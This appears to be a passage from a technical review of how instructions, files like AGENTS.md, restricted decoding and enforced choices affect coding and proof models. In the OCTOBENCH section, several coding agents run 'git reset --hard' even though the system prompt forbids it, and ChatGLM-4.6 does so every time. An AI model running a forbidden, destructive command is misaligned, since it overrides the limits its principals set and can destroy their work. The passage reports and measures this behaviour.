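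A simple, direct test for code could use five groups of prompts for the tree traversal task, one with no hint and one each with "you may use an explicit stack", "prefer an explicit stack", "you should use an explicit stack" and "you must use an explicit stack". The experimenter would count the programs that use an explicit stack and, separately, the programs that are correct. If 80 percent of programs used an explicit stack with "should" and 90 percent with "must", detecting the difference would take about 200 programs per group, by the formula given earlier.

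### Fixed and negotiable instructions

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which instructions coding agents follow when two conflict. It includes 32 tasks that each contain two contradictory instructions from different sources, such as the system prompt, the user's request, or a project file like AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for agents. A language model judged which instruction the agent had followed.

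In most of these conflicts, the models did not follow the project file. Across the eight models, they followed the system prompt over the project file in 61 to 94 percent of cases, and the user's request over the project file in 67 to 96 percent. The split was much more even when the system prompt conflicted with the user's request, with the models following the system prompt in 36 to 60 percent of cases.

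The outcome also depended on the subject. In three of the scenarios, the system prompt set a limit and the user asked the agent to break it.

| Limit in the system prompt | User's request | Agent kept to the limit (average of eight models) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emoji | Lots of emoji | 65% | 0–100% |
| At most 300 words | A detailed explanation | 33% | 0–67% |
| No `git reset --hard` | Run that command | 78% | 0–100% |

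The command in the last row can permanently delete unsaved changes to a project. Six of the eight models never ran it, while no model kept to the word limit reliably. It would be easy to conclude that models treat safety rules as fixed and style rules as negotiable, but the wording differed too. The system prompt called the command "ABSOLUTELY FORBIDDEN", in capitals, and put the word limit as a plain request to be concise. These scenarios can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the stakes. (Narula and colleagues' test of capitals was too small to settle what typography contributes.)

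A fourth scenario shows that emphatic wording doesn't guarantee compliance. The system prompt said the agent "MUST respond in English ONLY", but the user asked for Chinese because they could not read English. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the English rule first. The other models prioritized the user's language, which is arguably more helpful.

Individual models' compliance also varied surprisingly from rule to rule. ChatGLM-4.6 never used emoji when the system prompt forbade them, but it always ran the forbidden command, in some cases after checking the state of the project and suggesting a backup. The figures for single models are rough, since rates such as 17, 67 and 83 percent are consistent with only six trials. Still, a rule against a destructive command needs enforcement outside the prompt.

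Even when instructions don't conflict, agents rarely follow all of them. The main part of the benchmark has 217 tasks with an average of 33 checks each. Models passed 80 to 86 percent of the checks, but passed every check in only 10 to 28 percent of tasks. An agent given a long file of standing instructions is therefore likely to follow most of the rules and break a few.

### Standing instructions for coding agents

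Files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md typically describe a project's layout, test commands and conventions. Agent developers recommend them, and over 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether these files help agents complete real programming tasks.

The researchers used two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark, has 300 tasks from 11 popular projects whose developers had not written such a file. The researchers built the other set, CTXBench, which has 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects that did have one. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted each task once without a file and once with a file generated by a language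 model. On CTXBench, each agent also attempted each task once with the developers' own file.

| Type of file | Task set | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated | CTXBench | −2.0 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | CTXBench | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. The developers' files could still help slightly, because a gain of 2.4 points with that p-value is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

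The increase in cost is much clearer. Gloaguen and colleagues write that the developers' files raised costs by at most 19 percent, but 19 percent is the average in their own figures, and the cost for GPT-5.2 rose by about 42 percent.

Agents generally followed the file's instructions, so noncompliance doesn't explain the lack of a gain. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. However, a project whose file mentions uv probably relies on it anyway, and an agent might discover that for itself. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the same tasks with and without a file. With a file, agents used more project-specific tools, ran more tests, and searched and read more of the code.

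Much of this extra work did not bring the agents closer to a solution. Most of the generated files contained an overview of the project, but agents with an instruction file took at least as many steps as agents without one to reach a file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes several times, although the text was already in its prompt. Generated files also made GPT-5.2 write 14 to 22 percent more reasoning.

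The success rate may not measure everything these files are for. An agent succeeds if its code passes the tests, even if that code ignores the project's naming conventions. The files may also help less on CTXBench tasks because the researchers had a language model rewrite each task description to include precise specifications. Developers who give their agents vaguer requests might benefit more from the files.

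### Smaller studies of the same files

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models and far fewer tasks. The experiment used up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, with three runs per condition and 288 runs in total. The agents worked without a context file, with the project's context file in the prompt, or with reference pages they could look up when needed. For two of the three projects, these pages contained much more text than the original file.

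| Agent | No file | File in the prompt | Pages to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 59% | 57% | 53% |

The differences are well within chance, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. In Khatri's simulation, the study detected even a 30-point effect only 57 percent of the time. Many of the tasks were always solved or never solved by an agent, and a file can't make a visible difference to a task that the agent already solves every time. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

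Khatri also examined attempts that failed by only a few tests. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. The agent had missed a design decision that general advice about the project was unlikely to supply. Khatri then repeated two such tasks under all three conditions, and more context did not improve the results for either agent.

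The studies disagree more about cost than about success. Khatri cites Lulla and colleagues, who found that such files reduced running time and output, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Khatri proposes that earlier studies reached different results because they used different agents. This explanation is weaker than Khatri suggests, because two of the four combinations in the ETH Zurich study used Codex, although Khatri describes the study as covering only Claude models.

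In one project in Khatri's study, the instruction file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the pages to look up. The average attempt took about 45 minutes without the file and 34 with either kind of help, but the success rate did not change. These results come from a handful of tasks and could be chance, though it is plausible that this specific warning had its intended effect.

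It is harder to say whether some kinds of instruction are more useful than others. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) divided the contents of agent files into five categories: an overview, function descriptions, implementation details, tests and steps for rebuilding the project. For each of five small Python libraries, two models each wrote a file for each of the 31 combinations of categories, then rebuilt the library from that file alone. This produced 310 rebuilt libraries, with one run per condition.

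None of the libraries that Gemma 4 rebuilt passed all the original tests, compared with 13 percent of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the share was highest when the file included steps for rebuilding, at 16 percent, and lowest when it included implementation details, at 6 percent. These groups overlap because most files contained several categories, so comparing files with and without a category is more informative. About 6 percent of GPT-5.4's libraries passed with implementation details, and 20 percent passed without them. In a single comparison, a gap this large would occur by chance between 1 and 2 percent of the time. But with five categories to compare and only five libraries, this is at most weak evidence that the details did harm.

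The result also conflicts somewhat with the ETH Zurich study, in which removing particular categories from generated files made no difference. But in that study, Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents a working project and a separate task. In Polandra and colleagues' experiment, the file was the only description of what to build, so it was part of the task rather than a hint. Their experiment also had no condition without a file, so it can't show whether such files help.

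A model can follow an instruction without benefiting from it. The ETH Zurich agents changed their behavior in response to the files and did extra work, without a clear gain in success. An instruction can still be worth following for other reasons, such as consistency with the rest of a project, but then the experimenter should measure consistency.

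## When is it better to enforce a choice than to suggest it?

Enforcing a choice is worthwhile when the choice is very likely to be right and the model would often make a different one. A suggestion is safer when the hint may be wrong, but only if the model tends to ignore wrong hints. If a checker can recognize a successful result, trying several choices is often better than enforcing or suggesting a single one.

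### Ways to enforce a choice

The simplest way to enforce a choice is rejection, in which the software lets the model write freely and discards every output that makes a different choice. The remaining outputs keep the relative proportions they had in the model's unrestricted output.

Rejection can take many attempts, on average 1 / P(c) to get an output with the choice c. If a model does induction on zs in 1 proof out of 100, it needs 100 attempts on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that 100 attempts produce none. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that rejection with a fixed number of attempts therefore doesn't guarantee an output with the choice. A hint can make far fewer attempts necessary. If "prefer induction on zs" raises the rate to 41 percent, as in the earlier example, the average falls to between two and three.

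A fixed opening avoids this problem. The software writes `apply(induction xs)` and the model continues as if it had written the line itself. However, this also fixes the wording and position of the choice, so a model that would normally prove an intermediate claim before the induction no longer can. The opening also doesn't control what follows, so a program that begins by creating a table could still use plain recursion.

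Models can have trouble recovering from a bad opening. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) reports that openings from wrong answers lowered models' accuracy by up to 27.5 percent, while openings from correct answers raised it by up to 20.2 percent. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening, to make the model reconsider, helped little. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers cut a small model's failed solutions at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the paper's examples, the success rate was high for continuations from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low.

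These openings contained part of the work, so they may have larger effects than a single enforced line. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), models that started from the beginning of a correct solution did better, but many still went wrong later.

Some commercial models don't accept a fixed opening. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's models from Claude 4.6 onward return an error if the request ends with the start of a response. One of the suggested replacements is a feature, described in Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, that restricts the response to a given format. A developer could use it to require a field for the induction variable and allow only the value `xs`. The field would then always contain `xs`, but the proof in the next field could still use induction on `zs`.

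### How restricted decoding distorts choices

Anthropic's feature uses restricted decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens as the model writes. This enforces the rule in a single attempt, but it can change the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs.

In an example from Özgü and colleagues, a model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule permits only 00000 and strings that start with 1. Rejection would give each of the 17 permitted strings a probability of 1/17. With restricted decoding, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the rule then permits only zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) attributes this kind of distortion to a lack of lookahead. The decoder checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how many valid outputs it can lead to.

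*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can affect a program. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The model favors `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version. The correct function is `linalg.matrix_rank`. Another function, `matrix_power`, does something unrelated.

| Function | No restriction | Restricted decoding | Rejection |
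|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` (no longer valid) | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` (correct) | 19.2% | 20.1% | 45% |
| `matrix_power` (valid but wrong) | 0.2% | 57.7% | 0.5% |

The last column follows from the first if `matrix_rank` is the only invalid candidate. Restricted decoding performs so badly because it permits the token `matrix`, which could still lead to a valid name. The rule forbids `rank` only after the model has written `matrix_`, and by then `power` is the best option left.

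In Li and colleagues' method, the decoder goes back when `rank` turns out to be forbidden. It recalculates the probability of starting with `matrix`, which falls from 60 percent to 0.55 percent, and usually picks a different start. On function calls from real projects, this improved accuracy by up to 39 percent over ordinary restricted decoding. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to estimate how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid output. By a standard measure, this brought the distribution of outputs four to five times closer to what rejection would give, and generation took at most 25 percent longer than with plain restriction.

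A rule enforced token by token must also be checkable in unfinished output. This is easy for the name of an induction variable but hard for an algorithm, which may become clear only from the whole program. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a different type of model. A diffusion language model starts with a blank program and fills it in over several passes, so software can inspect a draft of the whole program and reopen the parts that break a rule. On a set of C++ problems, this raised the share of correct programs from 34.1 to 65.2 percent. But the corrections came from a second model trained on test results, and that extra information may explain some of the gain. The study tested correctness and security rather than the choice of algorithm.

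### How reliable does a hint have to be?

Suppose a theorem has two possible inductions. The model completes the proof 60 percent of the time with the right one and never with the wrong one. Without a hint, it picks the right induction half the time, so it succeeds 30 percent of the time. Correct advice raises the rate of right choices to 80 percent, and wrong advice lowers it to 40 percent. When the hint is enforced, the model always uses the induction in the hint.

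If hints are correct with probability r, the success rates are:

- No hint: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Advice: 0.6 × [0.8r + 0.4(1 − r)] = 0.24 + 0.24r
- Enforcement: 0.6r

Advice beats no hint when r, the fraction of hints that are correct, is above 0.25. Enforcement beats no hint when r is above 0.5, and beats advice when r is above 2/3. If 60 percent of hints are correct, the success rate is 30 percent without a hint, 38 percent with advice and 36 percent with enforcement.

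When the hint is correct, enforcing it instead of suggesting it raises the success rate by 12 points, from 48 to 60 percent. When the hint is wrong, enforcement lowers the success rate from 24 percent to zero. Enforcement is therefore better than advice only if hints are right more than twice as often as they are wrong. Advice is better than no hint if hints are right more than once for every three times they are wrong, because correct advice raises the success rate by 18 points and wrong advice lowers it by only 6.

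In general, let d be the rate of the right choice without a hint, a the rate with correct advice and b the rate with wrong advice. The thresholds are then:

- Advice beats no hint: r > (d − b) / (a − b)
- Enforcement beats no hint: r > d
- Enforcement beats advice: r > b / (1 − a + b)

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Assumption | Advice beats no hint | Enforcement beats no hint | Enforcement beats advice |
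|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Wrong induction succeeds 20% of the time | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Wrong advice lowers the right choice to 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Enforced proofs succeed only 50% of the time with the right induction | 25% | 60% | 92% |
| Model picks the right induction 90% of the time without a hint (95% with correct advice, 70% with wrong advice) | 80% | 90% | 93% |

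The second row shows that if the wrong choice sometimes succeeds, the differences between the methods shrink but the thresholds stay the same.

The third row matters most to the case for advice. If the model follows wrong advice as readily as correct advice, all three thresholds are 50 percent and advice is never the best option. Advice has an advantage only if the model can at least partly tell good hints from bad ones, which the wrong-hint arm described earlier would test.

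Models that follow hints more closely could lose this advantage, because advice has the same effect as enforcement if a model follows every hint. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models, and that a command such as "You MUST use this tool" may now make them overuse the tool.

The fourth row assumes that enforcement itself does some harm. If a forced opening or restriction reduces the success rate of the right induction from 60 to 50 percent, enforcement beats advice only when at least 92 percent of the hints are correct. The last row shows that it is hard to improve on a model that usually chooses well, which may partly explain why forced openings appeared to hurt one of Burton's provers.

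These calculations also assume that a correct hint is equally useful on every problem. If a lemma finder is right mostly on easy theorems that the model would have proved anyway, r makes its hints look more valuable than they are.

### Rules that exclude good programs

The fourth row has a counterpart in code generation. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested restricted decoding and found that it often made programs worse. They explain the results by comparing three sets of programs, which they call languages:

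- The **model language** contains the programs the model is reasonably likely to write.
- The **target language** contains the programs that are valid, for example under the rules of TypeScript.
- The **constrained language** contains the programs the restriction permits.

Ideally, the restriction permits every valid program and no invalid ones. In practice it may permit some invalid programs, which limits its benefit. It may also forbid some valid ones, which does more damage if those are the programs the model is most likely to write. The decoder then pushes the model toward programs it would rarely write otherwise, and the model may write them badly.

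The first experiment used an existing restriction for TypeScript that checks types, meaning whether the program uses numbers, text and other data consistently. The restriction doesn't support some common features, including calls to functions defined later in the file. Six models attempted each of 159 problems ten times with and without the restriction. The table gives the share of programs that passed all tests at a temperature of 0.1.

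| Model | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 72.3% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 46.5% | 50.3% |

Unrestricted decoding also did better at higher temperatures and on a second set of problems. These models are several generations old, but the cause of the failures doesn't depend on their age.

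In one problem, Gemma-2-2B began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined further down. The restriction allowed the letters `is` but blocked the rest because no such function existed yet. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, the built-in test for invalid numbers. The program compiled but gave wrong answers, much like the one with `matrix_power`. The restriction would have rejected 982 (23 percent) of the 4,231 compiling programs that this model wrote without it.

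In other cases the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time or tokens. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the same kind of failure, including JSON output that never stops adding blank space. But endless output can't explain most of the losses here, because Qwen's restricted runs hit a limit in only 3.5 percent of cases, while its score fell by 10 points.

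Biagiola and colleagues conclude that the restriction makes programs more likely to compile, but their figures support this mainly for weaker models at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0.1, 90.9 percent of Qwen's programs compiled with the restriction and 98.1 percent without it. The rate with the restriction is lower because unfinished programs and crashes of the restricting software count as failures.

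They also trained two models to write programs that the restriction accepts. Qwen's restricted score rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below its unrestricted score. Gemma-2-2B's two scores became almost equal, but only because its unrestricted score fell. The training problems came from the same benchmarks as the tests, so the benefit for new problems may be smaller.

A second experiment used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, where a restriction can permit every valid document. Biagiola and colleagues then removed individual features from the permitted set. The table gives the share of documents that exactly matched the reference solution, across 100 tasks with ten runs each.

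| Restriction | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| All valid documents permitted | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys (such as `a.b.c`) | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The restriction that permits all valid documents helped the weakest model a lot but didn't help the strongest, because it rarely made syntax errors. Forbidding a single optional space, which has no effect on a document's meaning, nearly eliminated the strongest model's correct answers. With that space forbidden, 97 percent of its runs hit the time or token limit. The time limit was 60 seconds, which this large model sometimes exceeded even without any restriction, so a longer limit might have reduced the loss.

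These results suggest checking what else a rule excludes when it enforces a choice of algorithm. A rule that bans recursion by forbidding functions to call themselves might also block a helper function the model needs. Stating the rule in the prompt as well could reduce the distortion by making the model more likely to choose a permitted approach from the start. Biagiola and colleagues did not test this combination.

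### Bans in a word game

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared bans stated in the prompt with enforced bans, using the game Taboo. In Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using certain related words. The study tested two small open models on 194 Italian cards, and ran one of the models both with and without written reasoning.

Two methods enforced the bans. One blocked every token that resembled part of a forbidden word. The other let the model finish each word, then went back and replaced it if it was forbidden. The table gives the share of descriptions that followed all the game's rules.

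| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt | Blocked tokens | Word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules more often when the ban was only in the prompt than when software enforced it. Enforcement eliminated almost all the forbidden words, but the model used the target word more often, which also breaks the rules. It did so in 2.1 percent of descriptions with the prompted ban, 7.7 percent with blocked tokens and 12.4 percent with the word check. The software never blocked the target word because it wasn't on the list of forbidden words. Adding it would be an easy fix, but the failure shows that enforcement covers only what the rule spells out.

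Blocking tokens could also forbid far too many words. One card's forbidden phrase, "per la miseria", contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), so the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and tokens that begin many unrelated words.

Enforcement may have produced better clues. People guessed the word from 38 percent of the descriptions written under enforced bans and 23 percent of those written under bans stated in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a blocked model finds more precise alternatives, while a model that has read the ban becomes too cautious. However, each percentage comes from only about 64 descriptions, and chance would produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time. Part of the gap may also come from descriptions that gave away the target word.

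Gemma-3-4B allows a fairer comparison because it gave away the target word equally rarely with a prompted ban and with blocked tokens. When it also acted as the guesser, the target was among its ten most likely guesses for 11.3 percent of the descriptions written with a prompted ban, 17.5 percent of those written with blocked tokens, and 24.7 percent of those written without a ban. Both bans seem to have made the descriptions less informative, and the prompted ban may have done so more.

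### Trying several choices

A proof assistant accepts any valid proof, whichever induction it uses. The model can therefore split its attempts between the two inductions, and the user doesn't need to know in advance which is right. The table continues the two-induction example, assuming that hints are correct 80 percent of the time and that every attempt at a theorem gets the same hint.

| Attempts | No hint | Advice | One enforced choice | Attempts split evenly between both choices |
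|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 43% | 48% | – |
| 2 | 51% | 67% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 99% | 80% | 99% |

Enforcing one choice is best for a single attempt but worst for ten, because more attempts can't make up for a wrong choice. Splitting the ten attempts gives a success rate of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent, without any hint.

Ten attempts without a hint do almost as well here, but only because the model varies its choice. Suppose it always picks the right induction for half of the theorems and always the wrong one for the rest. A single attempt still succeeds 30 percent of the time, but ten attempts without a hint succeed only 50 percent of the time, while splitting the attempts still gives 99 percent.

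*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method on school mathematics problems. As the researchers trained two small models on worked solutions, accuracy on single attempts kept improving, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts eventually fell. The researchers then forced each attempt to start with one of the model's eight most likely first words, picked at random. This recovered much of the loss and worked better than raising the temperature, particularly with 8 to 32 attempts.

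In a related experiment, starting with "Okay" or "To" affected how models reasoned, even though neither word named an approach. "Okay" led to longer answers with more checking, which improved performance on arithmetic in unusual number bases by up to 60 percent. "To" led to direct answers, which worked better for naming capital cities.

Splitting attempts evenly among the choices becomes less useful as the number of choices grows. If there were five possible inductions and only one worked, ten attempts would allow two per induction, and the success rate would be 84 percent. With ten inductions, each would get one attempt, and the rate would fall to 60 percent. A model that picks the right induction half the time without a hint would do better on its own, so it makes sense to limit the list to plausible choices and keep some attempts without a hint.

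The method is riskier for programs, because tests often miss a bad choice of algorithm. Suppose a safe approach passes the tests 60 percent of the time, and an unsafe one, such as running a stranger's text with Python's `eval`, passes 90 percent of the time. If the model picks the unsafe approach in 10 percent of attempts and the user keeps the first program that passes, 14 percent of the programs kept are unsafe. If the user splits the attempts evenly between the two approaches, the figure is

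(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't reduce this share. The user should exclude known bad approaches before splitting the attempts, or improve the tests to expose them. A test with a large input and a time limit can reveal a slow algorithm, and a simple check of the source code can find most calls to `eval`.
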